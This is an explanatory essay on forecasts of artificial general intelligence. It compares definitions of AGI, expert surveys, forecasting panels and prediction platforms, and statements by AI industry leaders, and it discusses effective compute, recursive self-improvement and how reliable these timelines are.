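# Timelines to artificial general intelligence and the argument that one small breakthrough could set off self-reinforcing progress

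## What do AGI, timelines and self-reinforcing progress mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as writing, programming, planning and research. A chess program, by contrast, may beat every human at chess but be useless for anything else. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes how AGI went within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

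People who build or study AI now publish forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and "about three years" is a common informal estimate. These forecasts depend on what the forecaster counts as AGI and how fast they expect AI to improve, and forecasters disagree about both.

### Three definitions of AGI

The most exact definition of AGI in current use comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and people with a strong forecasting record. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job. Running the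 system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with a professional working at the standard of 2025, which keeps the "human level" bar from rising as new tools, including AI, help people get more done.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more broadly. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just one with strong scores on narrow tests. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

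Shane Legg, another co-founder, uses a scale that starts at "Minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI is also capable of exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The next level, artificial superintelligence (ASI), far surpasses humans in every area.

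| | LEAP panel | Hassabis | Legg's "Minimal AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | The whole range of human minds, Einstein's included | A typical person |
| Tasks | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | All cognitive abilities | The cognitive tasks most people typically do |
| Limit on cost | Five times human labour | None stated | None stated |
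| How anyone would know | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | The Einstein Test | The system passes every typical task, and human teams with full access to it find no weak point after months of searching |

A system can meet the LEAP definition without being a Minimal AGI, so these definitions don't form a single scale with "Minimal" at the bottom. A system would meet the LEAP definition if it beat the 90th-percentile lawyer, accountant and programmer, and their counterparts in every other desk job, on 93% of their tasks, at twice the cost of a human. The same system might lose track of who is who in a video of a busy kitchen, and forget by morning what someone taught it the previous afternoon. Legg's testers would find those weak points within a day, so it would not be a Minimal AGI, and it would plainly lack the full range of abilities that Hassabis has in mind. If its running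 cost then quadrupled, it would fail the LEAP definition as well, although its abilities would be the same.

The example is close to reality. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg described the AI of the time as uneven. He called it superhuman in language and general knowledge but fragile in visual understanding and in continual learning, which is learning after training ends. In September 2026 Legg, Hassabis and a Google colleague opened a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the three wrote in their launch essay that AI still failed at some basic tasks, though they expected those gaps to close soon, and that Legg thought it premature to declare AGI achieved.

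Even one person's definition of AGI can vary. The launch essay, which Legg co-signed, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, sets the much lower bar of roughly matching the median human on *most* cognitive tasks.

Forecast dates for AGI depend partly on how it is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. The first was machines that outperform humans at every task, and the second was the full automation of labour, which also needs businesses to put the machines to work. The median answers were 69 years apart. Rewording a question without changing its definition can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But definitions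 do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Some forecasters avoid this trouble by choosing milestones within AI development itself. One milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of future AI progress, is the Automated Coder, an AI that can fully automate coding. An AI meets this standard if a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither system needs to be good at law or medicine. The milestones matter because they mark when AI could take over the work of making better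 AI.

### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when a named milestone will arrive. Some forecasters use the word more narrowly. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses "timelines" for the period until an Automated Coder or Superhuman AI Researcher exists, and "takeoff" for the period from then until superintelligence. A forecaster can expect a long timeline and a fast takeoff, or the reverse.

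A complete timeline is a probability distribution that gives each year a chance of being the year AGI arrives. Here is an invented example.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in that year | 6% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of that year | 6% | 16% | 25% | 32% | 38% | 43% | 47% | 50% |

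The other 50% is spread thinly over later decades, with some of it on "never". The most likely single year is 2028. The forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, which is the median. A newspaper could report any of these three dates as the forecaster's prediction. They differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive earlier than tomorrow, but there is no limit to how late it could be, and the long tail of later years puts the median well after the most likely year.

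When a public figure says "two to three years" without giving a probability, as Hassabis did in October 2026, a listener cannot tell which kind of date the speaker means.

Conditional forecasts are a further difficulty. The LEAP panel's dates for AGI (25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065) assume that it arrives before 2100, and the panel's median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% in the later 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine the median answers to two separate questions, but they show that "median 2050" is a somewhat more cautious forecast than it sounds.

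### What goes into progress

AI improves because developers use more computation, more data and better methods. Computation, or "compute", is the number of operations that chips carry out, especially while training a model. Data is the material a model learns from, and methods are the algorithms and training recipes. Researchers also need computation for the experiments they run to find better methods.

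Data may be the scarcest input. Genewein and colleagues warn that developers have nearly used up the internet's text, and that nobody yet knows whether data generated by AI systems, or gathered as they act in simulations and in the world, can provide enough new material quickly enough.

Better methods have much the same effect as more chips, so forecasters can combine the two in one number. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times the computation of last year's, using new methods that need only a third as much computation to reach any given result. The new run then has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of last year's.

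The real figures are close to this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better methods add a gain of about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. The gain from methods is the least certain of the three. They cite another estimate of sixfold a year, which would raise the total above twentyfold.

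A forecast of AGI is about what AI systems will be able to do, while effective compute measures only the inputs used to build them. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in effective compute every year produces steady progress of one step a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues think no one can yet say where the true relationship lies between these two cases.

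### When AI does the research

Chips, data and money come from outside the AI system, but a good enough AI can do research itself. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. An AI might find a more efficient training algorithm, run experiments unattended, or produce better training data for its successor, all without rewriting its own code. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, did a small version of the last by learning from games against itself, so each improvement gave it a better opponent. The loop can begin while people still do nine-tenths of the work, though its effect would probably be largest once AI did everything.

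A loop of this kind may level off, as AlphaZero's improvement eventually did. An "intelligence explosion" is recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains comes faster than the last. Whether one occurs depends on whether the gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding more. Exponential growth has a constant rate, such as one doubling a year. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

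Much of the argument about breakthroughs depends on the difference between a one-time jump and a rise in the rate of progress. Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, which grows tenfold a year. The milestone is then four years away. If someone found a trick tomorrow that made all training ten times as efficient, and progress then continued at the old rate, that one-time jump would bring the milestone to three years away. If there were no immediate gain, but effective compute grew a hundredfold a year from tomorrow on, the faster rate would bring it to two years away.

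If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a milestone that needs 100 million times today's level is eight years away. A one-time tenfold jump cuts the wait to seven years, and doubling the pace to a hundredfold a year cuts it to four. The jump saves one year however distant the milestone is, while the faster pace halves the wait, so the gap between them widens for more distant milestones. The jump is also easier to see, because it appears at once as a step in the trend, whereas the faster pace is only a slight bend for the first few months.

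Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about AI's new strength in software engineering ("SWE"), argues that AI being more useful for AI research is a sign of being further along and also makes progress faster from there. An advance that looks like an ordinary jump could therefore also raise the rate of progress if it improves AI's ability to do AI research.

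Genewein and colleagues name four routes by which AI might keep improving once AGI exists: more scaling (more computation and data with broadly the same methods), a shift to a new kind of method, large groups of AI agents working together, and recursive self-improvement. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a shorter essay, describes the same four. Three of them, scaling, new methods and AI-assisted research, are just as relevant to how AGI might arrive. The routes can run side by side and multiply one another's effects. Only scaling has a long record from which to extrapolate, and Genewein and colleagues consider forecasts that extend past a change of method almost uninformative.

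Most published dates for AGI are extrapolations from past progress. The rival view is that past progress may matter less than a single advance, perhaps a modest one, that starts AI improving AI. Any date for AGI therefore depends on whether it will come from current trends continuing, from one decisive advance, or from trends that carry AI to the point where such an advance becomes possible.

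## When do surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms expect AGI?

Forecasts of AGI come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels and websites that pool the public's predictions. Since 2023, most of their median forecasts have fallen between 2030 and 2050, but one version of the question produced a median of 2116.

| Who answered | When | What they put a date on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
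| AI researchers (738 in the whole survey) | 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2060 |
| The same survey | 2022 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2164 |
| 33 superforecasters (people with top records at predicting political events) | 2022 | Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI | 25% by about 2048 |
| AI researchers (1,714 answers) | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |
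| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2023 | Metaculus's definition | About 28% by 2030 |
| People who took the AI Futures Project's survey | 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
| Metaculus users (nearly 2,000 responses) | February 2026 | Metaculus's definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
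| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |

The median forecast for AGI is about seven years away on Metaculus and about 24 years away among the LEAP experts. The groups used different definitions and answered differently worded questions in different years, and some of them were already more interested in AI.

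### What AI researchers answered

The largest of these surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Grace has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

Its main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because "every task" includes physical work. The LEAP experts gave a slightly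 later date, even though their definition is less strict and leaves out physical work.

AI Impacts derived the 2047 figure from 1,714 answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years would pass before the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each answer therefore gave three points on a curve of rising probability over time. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each answer, and the average of these curves reaches 50% in 2047.

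Sarma and colleagues found that framing alone can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years, even though both forms of the question concern the same belief and should lead to the same date. A different mix of the two forms might well have produced a different headline result.

The method of averaging also affects the forecast date. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95%, a 40% and a 15% chance of existing by 2047. The mean is 50%, but the median is 40%, so combining the forecasts by their median would give a later date for a 50% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates this choice as having a high impact, but its author has "very low" confidence that switching to the median is an improvement.

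The author is much more confident that anyone who reports the survey should show how widely the answers vary, because a single year in a headline hides nearly all of that variation. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that some respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within a few years and others in hundreds of years.

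The researchers who chose to respond may also be unrepresentative. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed to its 15% response rate and suspected that researchers with little concern about AI risk often didn't open the survey and would have answered differently. This would most obviously affect the questions about risk, but it could also affect the AGI dates if people who dismiss the risks do so because they think AGI is far away.

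Researchers gave similar dates a decade ago. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 survey also included a question about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for machines doing every task.

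These answers are hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours observes that occupations are just bundles of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the chance of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. In the survey, the chance of HLMI instead reaches 50% by 2047, while the chance of full automation doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully *automatable*, which does not depend on whether any employer has automated them. This wording gives little support to Sarma and colleagues' assumption that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. A long delay would make sense if it did.

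80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep doing even if machines were better at them. AI Impacts had tried to exclude such cases with its instruction about the advantages of being human. The review also suggests that respondents did not think carefully about the questions.

Other answers in the survey make that suggestion more plausible. The researchers gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s. Yet their median estimate that AI could do an AI researcher's job was only 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043, even though HLMI would have to be able to do AI research. Some of this conflict may arise because the HLMI figure comes from an average curve, which a minority of very confident respondents can raise while barely moving a median. The researchers also thought there was about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines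 could do every task. It would be strange if automating the last occupations then took another 69 years.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 may exist because "task" suggests a short, separate piece of work of the kind AI already does well, while "occupation" suggests a whole person with colleagues, clients and responsibilities. If so, neither date is the result of much calculation, and both partly reflect what people pictured when they read the question.

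AI Impacts' reanalysis treats the two questions as attempts to measure the same belief and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The author is only moderately confident that pooling is right. Pooling makes a large difference, since the HLMI answers alone gave a 50% chance by 2047. The same researchers can therefore seem to expect AGI around mid-century or to think it unlikely by then, depending on which of their answers a writer uses.

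### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen. The panelists were therefore forecasting their collective opinion rather than when AGI would exist.

The institute can settle the question by polling the panel, whereas testing an AI against the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job would be an enormous project. But the panel may not agree until some time after such an AI exists. If a company released a system in 2040 that met the definition, researchers would still need to compare it with lawyers, accountants, engineers and other desk workers, and the evidence would have to convince the panel's doubters as well as its enthusiasts. If this took four years, a panelist who expected the system in 2040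 should answer 2044.

The panel could also agree too early, if a very impressive system won people over before it met every part of the definition. A delay seems more likely, because the definition covers every non-physical occupation and a doubter needs to find only one that the system can't do. The experts' median of 2050 is therefore probably somewhat later than the year in which they expect such a system to exist. We can't tell from their answers how much later.

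The panel's views on AI's impact also suggest that the vote is a demanding test. The institute asked panelists to place the AI of 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Experts on average gave a 24% chance to Level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to Level 10, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans, for a total chance of 35% that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their implied chance that the panel will have agreed on AGI by 2039 is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The comparison is rough, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but a fair number of experts seem able to imagine AI transforming society before their colleagues agree to call it AGI.

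### One definition, two decades of disagreement

Different definitions of AGI cannot fully explain why forecasts disagree, because three groups used the same definition and still gave dates almost twenty years apart. The definition comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and has a good record on near-term political and economic events. As of February 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029. Samotsvety's 2023 forecast implies about the same date. In 2022, the 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048.

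80,000 Hours criticises Metaculus's definition of AGI as too strict in one way and too loose in another. One of its four conditions requires general robotic abilities, so a system that could do any office job might not qualify. But none of the conditions tests whether a system can carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Metaculus date could therefore be earlier or later than the arrival of AI that can do most skilled desk work.

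The gap between the groups is partly due to timing. The superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their timelines. Samotsvety answered in 2023, and its own 2022 forecasts had also been considerably later.

The other cause is who takes part. Samotsvety's members had engaged much more deeply with AI than the superforecasters, and Metaculus's AGI question seems to attract people with an unusual interest in the subject. The same is probably true of the AI Futures Project's survey, which has the earliest median in the table. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers of a blog about AI to take part, and describes the previous year's respondents as having "fairly aggressive timelines".

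*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In this October 2026 survey, US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic answered the same questions. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

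Forecasts from the people closest to AI differ from those of other groups partly because of bias and partly because of information. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to go and work on it, but those who work on it also know more about it. Staff at an AI company use its tools all day and may see new models before the public does. Researchers cannot separate the two effects with a survey alone.

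### How quickly the answers go out of date

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Some of that shift may reflect a change in who responded. LEAP has a cleaner measure, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the question about AI's impact in 2040 twice, nine months apart. Their average answers rose slightly on the Technological Richter Scale, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer. This suggests that most forecasters revise gradually, with occasional large shifts after a surprise like ChatGPT.

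A forecaster's median date for AGI should move slightly later each year that AGI doesn't arrive and nothing surprising happens. The invented forecast from the previous section gave AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the new median is the date that splits the remaining 94% in half, which is about 2035. A median that stays the same from one year to the next is therefore a sign of slightly faster progress than the forecaster expected.

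In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI 50 years away. By early 2025, that had fallen to about six years. Over the following year the median date moved two years later, so by February 2026 the forecast wait was about seven years. About one year of that shift would have occurred even if the wait had stayed at six years.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one answer was already badly out of date when it was published. The median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium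 Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

People who were far off about mathematics aren't necessarily as wrong about AGI, which needs many other abilities. But every estimate in the table, including the LEAP panel's, is older than these results, so the respondents might well give earlier dates today.

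### How far to trust the estimates

Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on trends in computation, and scenario analysis. They consider all of these methods immature, mainly because the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI will arrive at most once. Metaculus users and superforecasters have earned their reputations by forecasting elections, conflicts and economic figures a year or two ahead. Their record is some evidence of good judgement, but that judgement may not carry over to a new technology decades away.

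Each method also has weaknesses. AI researchers understand the technology, but expertise in one kind of algorithm does not make them experts in forecasting a whole field. Many forecasters track progress with standard tests called benchmarks, which often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high to be distinguished. Nobody has independently validated the most influential mathematical models. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test those models as rigorously as climate models, and forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

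They do find that some of the inputs to forecasts have predictive value. Trends in computation follow from the economics of hardware, and investors have put their own money behind their expectations. The relationship between the size of a training run and the model's performance has also been fairly regular. These inputs are more useful for predicting the next few years than for predicting the date of AGI.

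Sarma and colleagues also give weight to the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and computation-based models, which they see as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. This seems only partly right, because the forecasters all saw ChatGPT succeed and many of them read one another's work. A shared overreaction or underreaction would therefore show up in every method. The shift is good evidence that AI progress has surprised people, but weaker evidence for any particular year.

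They advise using the forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, and deciding in advance what would be a reason to reconsider. Two of the triggers they propose are AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. They argue that either one would mean revising the assumptions behind the longer timelines.

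## Where does the figure of about three years come from, and how have such forecasts done?

The figure of "about three years" comes from what people who run, advise or follow the leading AI companies have said in interviews and talks. None of the surveys or panels has a median that close. These speakers seldom give a probability, and they have different milestones in mind. The table converts their statements into calendar years.

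| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | August 2023 | Seems like a well-educated human in an hour's conversation | Two or three years | August 2025 – August 2026 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 2026, maybe 2027 | 2026–2027 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two or three years | January 2027 – January 2028 |
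| Amodei | Early 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 50/50 on one to two years, maybe one to three | Early 2027 – early 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | Three to five years | January 2028 – January 2030 |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | AGI | Five or ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | Human-level AGI | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
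| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | October 2028 – October 2029 |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | July 2025 | AI transforms the world | About three years (AI builders), about six (Schmidt) | Mid-2028, mid-2031 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | By the end of 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | November 2026 | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | 2027–2030 |

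### Does the date keep moving?

Someone who answers "three years" every year has not really made a forecast, because the date never gets any closer. A simple test is to take two statements by the same person and divide the shift in the predicted date by the time between the statements. The result is 0 if the date has not changed, 1 if it has slipped a year for every year that passed, and negative if it has moved earlier. A small positive result is not a fault, since a median forecast should slip a little when a year passes without surprises.

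Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, scores exactly 1 on his two best-known statements, because they are 17 months apart and the forecast date moved by 17 months. In August 2023 he said on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast that AI might seem like a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation in "two or three years". In January 2025 he again said two or three years, this time for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks (Browne, 2025, *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*).

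But the second milestone is much harder than the first, so it should have a later date. Amodei had said in 2023 that AI able to take over most AI research, or to change the economy seriously, might come some time after AI that could hold such a conversation. The 2023 forecast also looks reasonable. By August 2026, when its window closed, most people who talked with a leading model for an hour would probably have felt they were talking with someone well educated.

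Amodei's forecasts of a "country of geniuses in a data center" are a fairer test, because the milestone stays the same. The phrase means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners and can do the digital work that humans do. In an October 2024 essay, he expected it in 2026, maybe 2027. In early 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 50/50 hunch of one to two years, or maybe one to three. The middle of his forecast had moved from about the end of 2026 to between August 2027 and February 2028, a delay of 8 to 14 months over 16 months, which gives a score between 0.5 and 0.9.

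So Amodei's predicted date has moved later, but by slightly less than the time that has passed. He said in the same interview that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, and he put the chance of arrival within ten years at 90%. He also hedged his January 2025 forecast. Windows Central quotes him as saying "I don't know if it'll be 2027" and adding that it could plausibly take longer, though not much longer. Headlines leave out much of this hedging. By late January 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting his latest essay as a forecast that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years.

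The result for Hassabis depends on which of his statements one compares. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away". His October 2026 figure of two to three years covers nearly the same dates. The middle of his forecast moved by three months in 21 months, for a score of 0.14. But in March 2025 he had said five or ten years. Measured from that statement, the middle of his forecast moved more than three years earlier, from late 2032 to spring 2029.

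He was also inconsistent within a single week. During the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years. In an onstage conversation at the same meeting, later released as a World Economic Forum podcast, he stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. These answers don't fit together well, because the five-to-ten-year range starts in January 2031, when by his other estimate AGI is as likely as not to exist already. Kanchwala adds that he gave three to five years at another point in 2026, and calls the exact trajectory disputed.

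Hassabis seems to choose his ranges loosely in conversation, so a difference of a year or two between them means little. His October statement deserves more weight because he presented it as a change of mind, saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

Legg's date has been the steadiest. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he forecast human-level AI with an average date of 2028. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he still expected minimal AGI at about that time. Minimal AGI may be easier than what he had in mind in 2011, but his forecast date has clearly not moved later as the years passed.

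### A "consensus" about several different things

Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, popularised the idea that the whole industry agrees on a short timeline. In April 2025 he argued that AI would change every aspect of human life within years and called this view the "San Francisco Consensus", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025).

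The wording of the forecast varies a good deal. RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organisers' summary of a talk he gave in Paris that July, reports that many AI builders expected the world to transform in about three years, while Schmidt himself expected it to take about six. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* reports the same talk as a consensus on "three to six years", which combines the builders' estimate with Schmidt's, although he disagreed with them.

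Schmidt has also given similar timelines for quite different milestones. A week after the Paris talk, he wrote that specialised AI "savants" in every field were likely within five years (Fortune, 2025). At Harvard in December, he predicted AI that learns on its own in four years. In his essay *The San Francisco Consensus*, he wrote that many AI experts expect superintelligence in two to five years. These milestones could arrive many years apart, and none of them is AGI under the definitions that the surveys use. The State of AI Report 2026 also refers to "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

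Schmidt's essay also lists two other beliefs that most leaders of AI development share: that larger models will keep driving rapid progress, and that AI better than humans at many tasks will bring unprecedented benefits. The short timeline depends largely on the first belief. If that belief is wrong, most of the people who agree on the timeline will be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

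Patel's change of mind is more informative, because he had been sceptical of short timelines. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly come in 2027.

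Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. He answers that AI research hardly needs this. Mathematicians want understanding, and a list of proved conjectures gives them only part of it. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and it can find out by running the recipe. A system that solves thousands of well-defined problems without any deep new idea might therefore be more useful to AI research than to mathematics.

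This is a good reason to expect AI research to speed up, but a weaker reason to accept the date of 2030. That date also depends on faster AI research leading soon afterwards to expert-level AI in every other field, including fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gave it about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so a person can take "about three years" seriously as a possibility while expecting it to take more than a decade.

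### What insiders know and what they gain

Besides seeing new models early, company leaders know about research results that their companies keep secret. In 2023 Amodei described Anthropic's "compute multipliers", new methods that have the same effect as extra computation. Anthropic shares each one only with employees who need to know about it. Outsiders who estimate effective compute have to guess at these gains.

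At Davos in January 2026, Amodei also cited some Anthropic engineers who had told him they no longer wrote code but edited what the model wrote. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's job, from start to finish, within six to twelve months.

Inside knowledge of this kind is most useful for forecasting the next year or two, because it concerns models in training and data centres on order. It helps much less with predicting abilities that nobody yet knows how to build. Hassabis, sitting beside Amodei, thought AGI might still need "one or two missing ingredients", such as the ability to come up with a new hypothesis as well as test an existing one. Both men had excellent inside information, but their forecasts differed by several years.

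Short dates also help companies raise money. Amodei made his January 2025 forecast while Anthropic was negotiating a $2 billion funding round that would value it at $60 billion, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"*.

At a conference in Berkeley in August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement the core investment case behind the industry's spending, according to 鲍 (Bao) in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He admitted that AI revenue could not yet support that spending, which at Google alone was about $200 billion for the year. At the same event, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028. Investors would find such sums much harder to justify if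 they expected it in 2045.

Hassabis himself has warned that companies should not use AGI as a marketing term, in an interview that heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* describes. Amodei has another motive, since he uses his short timelines to persuade governments and the public that the risks are urgent. These motives don't make the forecasts wrong, but a company leader who privately expected AGI in 2040 would have good reasons not to say so in an interview.

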